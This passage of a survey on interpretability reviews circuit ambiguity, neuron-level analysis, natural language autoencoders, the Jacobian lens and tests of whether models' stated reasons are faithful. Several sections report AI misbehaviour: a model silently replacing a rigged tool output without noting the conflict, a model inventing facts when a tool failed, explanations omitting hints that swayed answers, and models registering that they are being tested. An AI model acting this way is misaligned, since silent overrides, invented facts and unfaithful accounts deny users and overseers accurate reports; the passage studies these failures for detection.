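In their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. The researchers tried to find out which method their network used, and where in the network it did so.

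Researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical step to each neuron in a circuit so that the neuron's activations always matched that step. They found about 536 such assignments per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate methods and looking for neurons that behaved like the methods' intermediate steps under intervention. Both methods fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. This is the more worrying result because researchers rely on intervention to confirm attribution graphs.

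As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow these to one. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. If two explanations of the 40 mg answer make the same predictions for when the leaflet changes, when the nurse's hint changes and when both are missing, a nurse has little reason to care which is right. But an examiner usually wants to know what the model will do with a medicine it hasn't been tested on, and two explanations that have matched on every test so far could make different predictions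 for that medicine.

Another reply is to set stricter standards. Researchers could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal justification for each part it leaves out. They could also require it to pass several kinds of test. These standards should eliminate some rival explanations, though Méloux and colleagues do not show that only one would remain.

The problem may also be specific to toy networks. A language model uses the same neurons for a vast number of things, which may leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who believes they don't should show why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

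Some of the 85 circuits may also reflect real redundancy. Haiku seems to have reached "Austin" by two routes at once, so it would be a mistake to look for a single true route. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. For the nurse's question, this suggests reporting the basis as a list of tested dependencies, such as "the answer changes with the leaflet and not with the hint", and treating any account of the steps in between as less certain.

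### Neurons as reasons

A graph shows what caused an answer, but a cause need not be a good reason. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, the philosophers Hornischer and Leitgeb propose a way to measure how good a reason a neuron's activity is. They start from a theory in which a reason supports a proposition with a certain strength, and the strengths of different reasons can be added together.

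Researchers first choose a set of cases, which Hornischer and Leitgeb call possible worlds. These might be test images with their correct labels. A neuron's reasons vector $r$ lists its activation $r_k$ in each case $k$. The neuron's activity counts as a reason for a proposition $A$ if it tends to be higher in cases where $A$ is true. To calculate how strong a reason it is, they start with a probability $b_k$ for each case and update it:

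$$b_r(A) = \frac{\sum_{k\in A} e^{r_k} b_k}{\sum_{k} e^{r_k} b_k}.$$

The strength is half the logarithm of the factor by which this update multiplies the odds of $A$:

$$\text{strength} = \frac12 \log\left(\frac{b_r(A)/(1-b_r(A))}{b(A)/(1-b(A))}\right).$$

Suppose a neuron responds when a nurse suggests 40 mg, and researchers test it on four equally likely cases. Its activations are 2 and 1 in the two cases where the label gives 40 mg, and 0 and −1 in the two where the label gives another dose. The odds that the label gives 40 mg were 1 before the update and are $(e^2+e)/(1+e^{-1}) = e^2$ after it, so the strength, which is half the change in log-odds, is 1. If the nurse in the third case had wrongly suggested 40 mg, raising the activation from 0 to 2, the strength would drop to 0.13.

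This makes the method useful for hints, since it measures how well a nurse's suggestion tracks the correct dose. The result depends on the choice of cases, so a neuron that responds to hints would be a strong reason in a hospital where nurses are usually right but a weak one in a test set full of misleading suggestions.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tried the method on LeNet, a classic network that recognises handwritten digits. In one example, a neuron favours the proposition that the image shows a 3 with a strength of 2.36, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 112. They also tested whether the strengths predict the effects of interventions. For every digit except 1, reversing the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed the correct digit always stopped the network from giving that digit. Making the network give a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60 percent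 of the time for seven of the ten digits.

Measuring strength requires correct labels, so nobody can apply the method directly to a question without a known answer. The interventions are necessary because a neuron can be a strong reason for an answer even if the model doesn't use that neuron. Roughly, an examiner can use the reasons vector to assess whether a signal supports the claim, and an attribution graph to assess whether the model relied on it. The examiner needs both to say that the model gave the right dose for a good reason.

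### The return to individual neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a network's own neurons, while Ameisen and colleagues trained 30 million artificial features because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had believed.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. It used this finding to trace circuits directly through the neurons. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated functions. Cammarata estimates that about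 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7 percent have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how weak activations are counted and what counts as a single function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about a password-cracking tool and in texts about the Bible. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

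If these findings hold up, examiners could build graphs from the model's actual components instead of training a transcoder to imitate them. Tracing would take less work, and the graphs would have no error terms from imperfect imitation. Interventions would also change the model itself rather than an approximation of it. This would remove one of the main reasons to doubt that a graph describes the model.

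It's less clear whether the graphs would be small enough to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, argues that few neurons matter at any one token. In the model they tested for this, keeping only the most active neurons, about 8 percent of the total, raised the prediction error by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the companies that make closed models can check whether the findings extend to those models.

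Working with neurons would also leave attention unexplained, so the problem of the look-alike label would remain. Even an easily interpreted neuron doesn't always reveal the basis of an answer. If a neuron promotes "40" in texts about many medicines, finding it active shows that it promoted the figure, but the examiner still has to find out what activated it.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Many of them typically have to be changed before a model gets the fact wrong. So if an examiner switches off one neuron that seems to store the maximum dose and the model still answers 40 mg, the model may well have recalled the figure through the others.

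## Translating internal states into words

An attribution graph is hard to read because a person has to label, group and test its features for each prompt. Three newer tools turn an activation directly into text. An examiner could apply one just before the model answers "40 mg" and read a description that mentions a leaflet, a nurse's hint or a typical dose, but it is harder to find out whether the description is true.

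### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a version in which the compressed form is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study:

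- The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in four or five short passages. The researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt, in the place where a token's vector would normally go.
- The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. It is a shortened copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from.

If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

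$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\bigr], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

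$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and using the descriptions reduces it to 0.24, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE measures only how closely activations match, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the statements in a description are true.

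The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. This keeps the descriptions in fluent English, but it doesn't make them true, and they may inherit Opus's assumptions about how language models think.

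### What reconstruction rewards

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer produces "maximum dose of 40 mg, copied from the leaflet". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words "dose", "40 mg" and "leaflet" alone. If the description were "maximum dose of 40 mg, recalled from training and matching the leaflet", the reconstruction might be just as close, even though this description gives a different basis for the answer. Any difference in the score would depend on how much the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of which description was true.

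Interventions can distinguish these descriptions, because the descriptions imply different results when someone changes the leaflet. But according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of these autoencoders rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, consider activations and reconstructions that researchers have scaled to length 1. The lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description $z$ is then

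$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error stays at 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing by including this information.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. The reconstructor receives a noisy version of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so a description that rules out two directions now helps. In three open models, training with this reward kept much of the usual gain in useful information, and unsupported claims increased less than they do with normal training.

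### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words without needing a model to write descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026.

A small change to an activation in a middle layer slightly changes the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. It differs from text to text, so the researchers average it over positions in 1,000 prompts:

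$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then converting the result into word scores the same way the model does after its last layer.

Because the lens averages effects across texts, it misses those that cancel out. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score for "leaflet" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts. The average is 2, so the lens associates this direction with "leaflet". If a change in another direction raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two, the average is zero and the lens doesn't associate that direction with the word. A word near the top of the list is therefore one the model is "poised to verbalize", meaning that across many contexts, an activation like this makes the model more likely to produce the word now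 or later, even if the word never appears in this answer.

The lens can reveal intermediate steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it lists "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps in 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. When the dose was 1,000 mg, it listed "safe" and "safely".

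Much of what a model does doesn't appear in these lists or doesn't depend on what they contain. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The directions the lens picks out accounted for at most about 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

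Simple recall may also bypass the lens directions. When the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each position, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell sharply. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve these directions. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself, removing them lowered its score to well below that of a smaller Claude model.

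If the model recalled the 40 mg, the lens might therefore show nothing about where the figure came from. Numbers are another difficulty, since swaps worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers along the directions for those words. Even if "leaflet", "nurse" and "forty" all appeared, the list wouldn't show whether the figure came from the leaflet or the nurse, because it doesn't show how its words are related.

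### Activation oracles

An activation oracle, introduced in 2025, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they already know the answers, for example because an instruction in the conversation determines them. An examiner could ask an oracle whether the 40 mg came from the leaflet.

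An oracle's question suggests an answer, so the oracle can guess something plausible without using the activation, whereas a verbalizer receives no question to guess from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewording shifted their scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B reached an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. On arithmetic problems, it made up numbers regardless of the problem.

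### An ignored tool result

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In the case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyse, a user asks the model to use a code-running tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reports 491 and doesn't mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also required it to report results accurately.

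The full transcript shows that the model didn't copy the tool's result, 492, but it doesn't show where 491 came from. The model might have worked it out before calling the tool, or it might have recalculated after receiving the result, which would amount to checking the tool.

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and had gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active in the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, attention brought in both results, but the earlier one more strongly. The graph therefore supported the descriptions' main point, but it also showed that the model had not ignored the tool's result entirely.

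This is good evidence about the basis of the claim, because two quite different methods both indicate that the model based its answer on a calculation it made before using the tool. The user had asked for a calculation with the tool, so they would naturally assume that the tool had produced 491.

It doesn't show that this was a reliable way to get the answer. The model happened to be right and the tool wrong. If the tool had been right and the model's early calculation off by one, the same competition between the two results could have produced a false answer. Someone would still have to measure how often the model overrides the tool when the tool is right.

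It is also unclear why the model gave its earlier answer, 491, rather than 492. It may have recognised that 492 was wrong, or the signal for 491 may have been stronger. The descriptions referred to deception and to an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Suppressing the features for 91 and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the whole account directly.

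The Jacobian lens results were similarly ambiguous in another test, where Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output. The word "hiding" appeared before the wrong output arrived, and "secret" appeared right after. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the instructions, which presented tool calls as private. "Secret" could have the same origin, so neither word shows that the model intended to deceive.

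An examiner would need interpretability tools most when nothing looks wrong. If the tool the model called had correctly returned 491, the transcript would look the same whether the model had used that result or its own. Likewise, a model that looks up a maximum dose in a hospital's database might answer 40 mg from memory, and nobody would notice as long as the database also gave 40 mg. If the hospital then lowered the maximum to 30 mg, the model might still answer 40 mg.

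### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues measured this rate for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the studied model had read. They also measured how useful the descriptions were by having a language model answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

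| Model studied | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

A description can be useful even though most of its claims lack support. One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the singer Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but supplied three invented ones. Some unsupported claims may still be accurate about the model, for instance if they describe something it inferred. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate stayed flat in the Claude models.

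The verbalizer's claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than its claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur across its descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Checking for repetition takes a lot of computation, since the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation. In the dose case, an examiner could put some trust in a repeated theme such as "information from a document" but very little in a single mention of "40 mg on page 2".

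The reconstructor offers another possible check, since deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this only a weak test. Deleting false claims related to the text's subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and to truth only because true claims tend to be closest.

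Developers can train for accuracy more directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied similar rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. But the judging model could check only claims about the text and what might come next. It was instructed not to reward or penalise claims about the studied model's inner state, which are the ones that matter for the basis of an answer.

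### Claims about the model's thinking

A researcher can check the claim that a text mentions a Korean king by reading the text, but has no such reference for checking the claim that a model relied on an earlier calculation or suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that their findings about false claims don't carry over to claims about the model's thinking. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises looking for themes and confirming them by other means.

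The researchers tested claims about thinking indirectly, using a model's suspicion that it is in a test. They can't observe this suspicion, but they can change things that ought to raise or lower it:

- They compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use. Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned it. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two triggered the measure, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
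- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often or less often, as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same in all of them.

This shows that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that what they track needn't be a belief. An internal state that merely registered artificial wording or an exam format would respond to these changes in the same way. The share of transcripts that trigger the measure also doesn't show how confident the model is, so a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model is 20 percent sure it is being tested.

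A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

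In a second experiment, the model was told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the word it inserted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief the model held. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. Either way, the state affected the choice, but the experiment doesn't show what kind of state it was.

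### Predicting what would change the answer

The claim that the 40 mg rests on the nurse's hint is a claim about what the model would have done without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders, oracles and sparse autoencoders help predict what a model would do in such counterfactual cases in *Would this change your answer?*.

Researchers first collected unexpected behaviour from realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts. They then gave another AI model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour.

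None of the three tools was better than the transcript alone for making these predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's output only 0.6 percent of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a case even closer to the nurse's hint. They showed Qwen3 8B 30 exam questions with a mark next to each correct option, then one with the mark next to a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description whether the mark was the cause. Scores on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the improved versions of the autoencoder clearly raised them. They suggest that a single activation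 may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

Describing activations in words worked better for detecting made-up answers. In some clerical tasks, a broken tool kept Qwen from finding the requested fact, and it invented one without admitting it. Some descriptions of the activations at the invented fact contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of descriptions from honest transcripts contained similar phrases. If the method also works for questions about medicines, it could warn a nurse that a chatbot has invented a dose, but the absence of a warning would be weak evidence that the dose was real.

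Deleting the hint and asking again is a more direct test of whether it influenced the answer than reading a description of the model's internal states. But a long prompt may contain dozens of possible influences, and if the description repeatedly mentions a leaflet, the examiner has a reason to try removing that first.

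## Whether a model's own account of its reasons is accurate

The nurse could simply ask the model why it answered 40 mg, and models often explain themselves unprompted. Their accounts come in four kinds:

- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its answer, such as "the patient weighs 80 kg, so 0.5 × 80 = 40".
- An after-the-fact explanation answers the question "why did you say 40?"
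- A citation names a source for the answer, such as the leaflet.
- An introspective report describes the model's internal state, for example whether it had the figure in mind before it read the leaflet.

A model's account of its reasons is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Nobody can judge this from how convincing the account sounds. Models learn from a vast amount of text in which people give good reasons, so they can write a sensible explanation for almost any answer.

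### Changing a suspected reason

The basic test is to change something that may have influenced the answer, and see whether the answer and the account change together. Suppose the nurse writes "it's 30, isn't it?" instead of "it's 40, isn't it?" There are four possible results:

| Answer | Account | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to 30 | Mentions the hint | The account is faithful about the hint |
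| Changes to 30 | Doesn't mention the hint | The account leaves out something that mattered |
| Stays at 40 | Gives the hint as a reason | The account credits the hint with an influence that the test didn't find |
| Stays at 40 | Doesn't mention the hint | The test found no problem |

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test to show that models can write plausible reasoning that leaves out the true cause of their answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked again with a hint towards a different answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought often didn't mention the hint.

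Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, applied the test to after-the-fact explanations. They call an explanation epistemically faithful if it reflects the internal evidence the model relied on. Some hints were opinions, such as a Stanford professor favouring option C. Others hid the answer in metadata or in code that resembled a grading program, or presented it as the result of unauthorised access. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers asked it to explain its choice. Another model judged whether the explanation credited the hint, and agreed with human raters about 93 percent of the time. Both open and closed models mostly left the hint out.

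They then used an interpretability method to improve the explanations. It estimates how relevant each token of the question was to the answer. While the model writes its explanation, the researchers increase its attention to the relevant tokens:

$$A_i' = A_i + \alpha R_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is the attention to token $i$, $R_i$ is its relevance between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.06$, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, a token with attention 0.02 and relevance 0.9 would have its attention raised to 0.074. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the text repetitive. The adjustment made explanations significantly more faithful in both models tested, but an explanation that relies on it can only be as accurate as the relevance scores.

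The test also needs a hint that changes the answer. If the nurse suggests 40 and the model would have answered 40 anyway, the model has no change of answer to explain, even if the hint made it more confident.

### Removing evidence from a forecaster

Forecasting models state a probability with each answer, so researchers can measure influences too small to change the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that predicts news events. The model is given a question, usually with several news articles, and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

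The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three attempts at each prompt and measured how far it moved. They also measured how much the reasoning changed. Because the model words its reasoning differently every time, they corrected for normal variation:

$$\text{change in reasoning} = \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{article removed}).$$

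The similarity score combines shared words with shared sequences of characters. If two attempts at the original prompt have a similarity of 0.60, and attempts with and without the article have a similarity of 0.52, the change is 0.08. A change of zero or less means the reasoning varied no more than it does between attempts at the original prompt.

The change in reasoning was only weakly related to the change in probability, with a rank correlation of 0.22. In 460 comparisons, removing the article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23 percent), the reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation, so someone comparing the texts couldn't have told that the article mattered.

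The true rate of hidden influence could be lower than 23 percent. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" barely changes the similarity score, although it may be the change a faithful account should make. An average of three attempts may also move by 5 points by chance, in which case there is no influence to report. The true rate could also be higher, because reasoning can change a lot without revealing what the article contributed.

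In another experiment, the researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2 percent of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7 percent. On just 12 questions (2.5 percent), it adopted the evidence without mentioning it in any of its three attempts. Those 12 make up 2.9 percent of the questions on which the article swayed it.

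Sarfati and colleagues warn that this "stealth rate" of 2.9 percent isn't directly comparable to the 23 percent for removed articles, because the two are shares of different things. The criteria also differ, since one experiment tested for a mention of the article and the other for any change in the text.

The model's accounts of the false articles were mostly faithful, but Sarfati and colleagues found that it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. A faithful account of a bad basis is still useful, because if a model names a forged leaflet as its source, the nurse at least knows which document to check.

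The researchers also measured changes in the score of a probe they had trained to predict from the activations whether a forecast would turn out correct. Across 1,792 cases from both experiments, the change in the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84 percent of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, they still did so 78.5 percent of the time.

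Sarfati and colleagues overstate what the probe can do when they call it a lie detector. The 0.57 includes the added articles, whereas the 0.22 for the text covers only the removed ones. The probe and the stated probability also both estimate whether the forecast is right, so one would expect them to move together more than the probability and the wording do. And the probe can't identify which article was responsible, which the researchers knew because they had removed it. A different probe in the study had a clearer advantage, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The researchers chose that probe because it was better calibrated than other kinds.

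### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately by inserting an empty block in place of its reasoning. On 67 percent of the main test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. On two other question sets, the figures were 56 and 64 percent. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points, and when the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one 4 percent of the time.

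Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured more precisely when a model settles on an answer. They asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they calculated

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

using the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it had to continue with one at that point. A $\delta$ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 percent of the probability that the two share. The researchers counted the model as committed once $\delta$ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 and didn't switch sides again. In the four main versions of the task, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could tell the answer, on average. In eight cases the model committed early to a wrong answer, so $\delta$ tracks what the model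 is going to answer, not what is true.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this makes written reasoning unfaithful. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may still write down accurate reasons for the diagnosis. Similarly, if a model has its answer before it starts to write, the written reasons could still be the ones that produced the answer.

How early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off the reasoning at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations so far, the model had to answer immediately, and another model read the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

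On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the reader caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, the researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader grew more accurate during the reasoning, with zero meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions seems to have been partly performative.

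On the recall questions, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed more of their reasoning to reach an answer, which suggests that models will need written steps for fewer tasks as they become more capable.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Written reasoning is good evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't reach that answer without it. Suppose a model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, and the calculation takes several steps. An examiner could first make the model answer without writing out its reasoning. If it fails, but succeeds when it writes the reasoning out, the reasoning probably contributed. The examiner could then change "80 kg" to "60 kg" in the reasoning, leave the prompt alone, and let the model continue. If it now arrives at 30 mg instead of 40 mg, it is using the figures in the written reasoning.

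A question can be hard without meeting this condition. Forecasts are hard, but reasoning barely improved them, because it can't supply missing news. Sarfati and colleagues looked at how widely the forecaster's probability was spread over possible answers before it reasoned, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability. They divided the questions into three equal groups:

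| Spread before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

In the group with the widest spread, only 5 percent of prompts contained the correct answer, so the model needed more evidence rather than more reasoning. A wide spread over possible doses would similarly suggest that the model is guessing, even if its reasoning looks careful.

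A model's written reasoning can leave out an influence on its answer even when the model relies on that reasoning. In the cosine problem described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the 0.8 it had written down in its later steps, but it had chosen 0.8 because that would lead to the user's answer. Changing the written value would show that the later steps depended on it, but only changing the user's suggestion would show where that value came from.

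Expressions of doubt are some evidence that a model's written reasoning is genuine. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's confidence shifted substantially. Their results were inconsistent on whether the shift came at the same point in the text as these expressions. A sentence like "wait, that can't be right" therefore suggests that the model was uncertain at some point in the response, but not necessarily when it wrote that sentence.

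### Correct citations that the model did not use

A citation can be correct, in that the source supports the statement, without being the reason the model made it. A model could recall 40 mg from training, notice that the leaflet also gives 40 mg, and cite the leaflet. The nurse can check that the leaflet supports the figure by reading it. To find out whether the model used it, someone has to change the leaflet's figure, for example to 30:

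| New answer | Citation | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | The leaflet | The answer depended on the leaflet |
| 40 mg | The leaflet | The answer came from elsewhere, and the citation is now wrong |
| 40 mg | The leaflet, with a note that it gives 30 | The model read the leaflet but trusted something else more |

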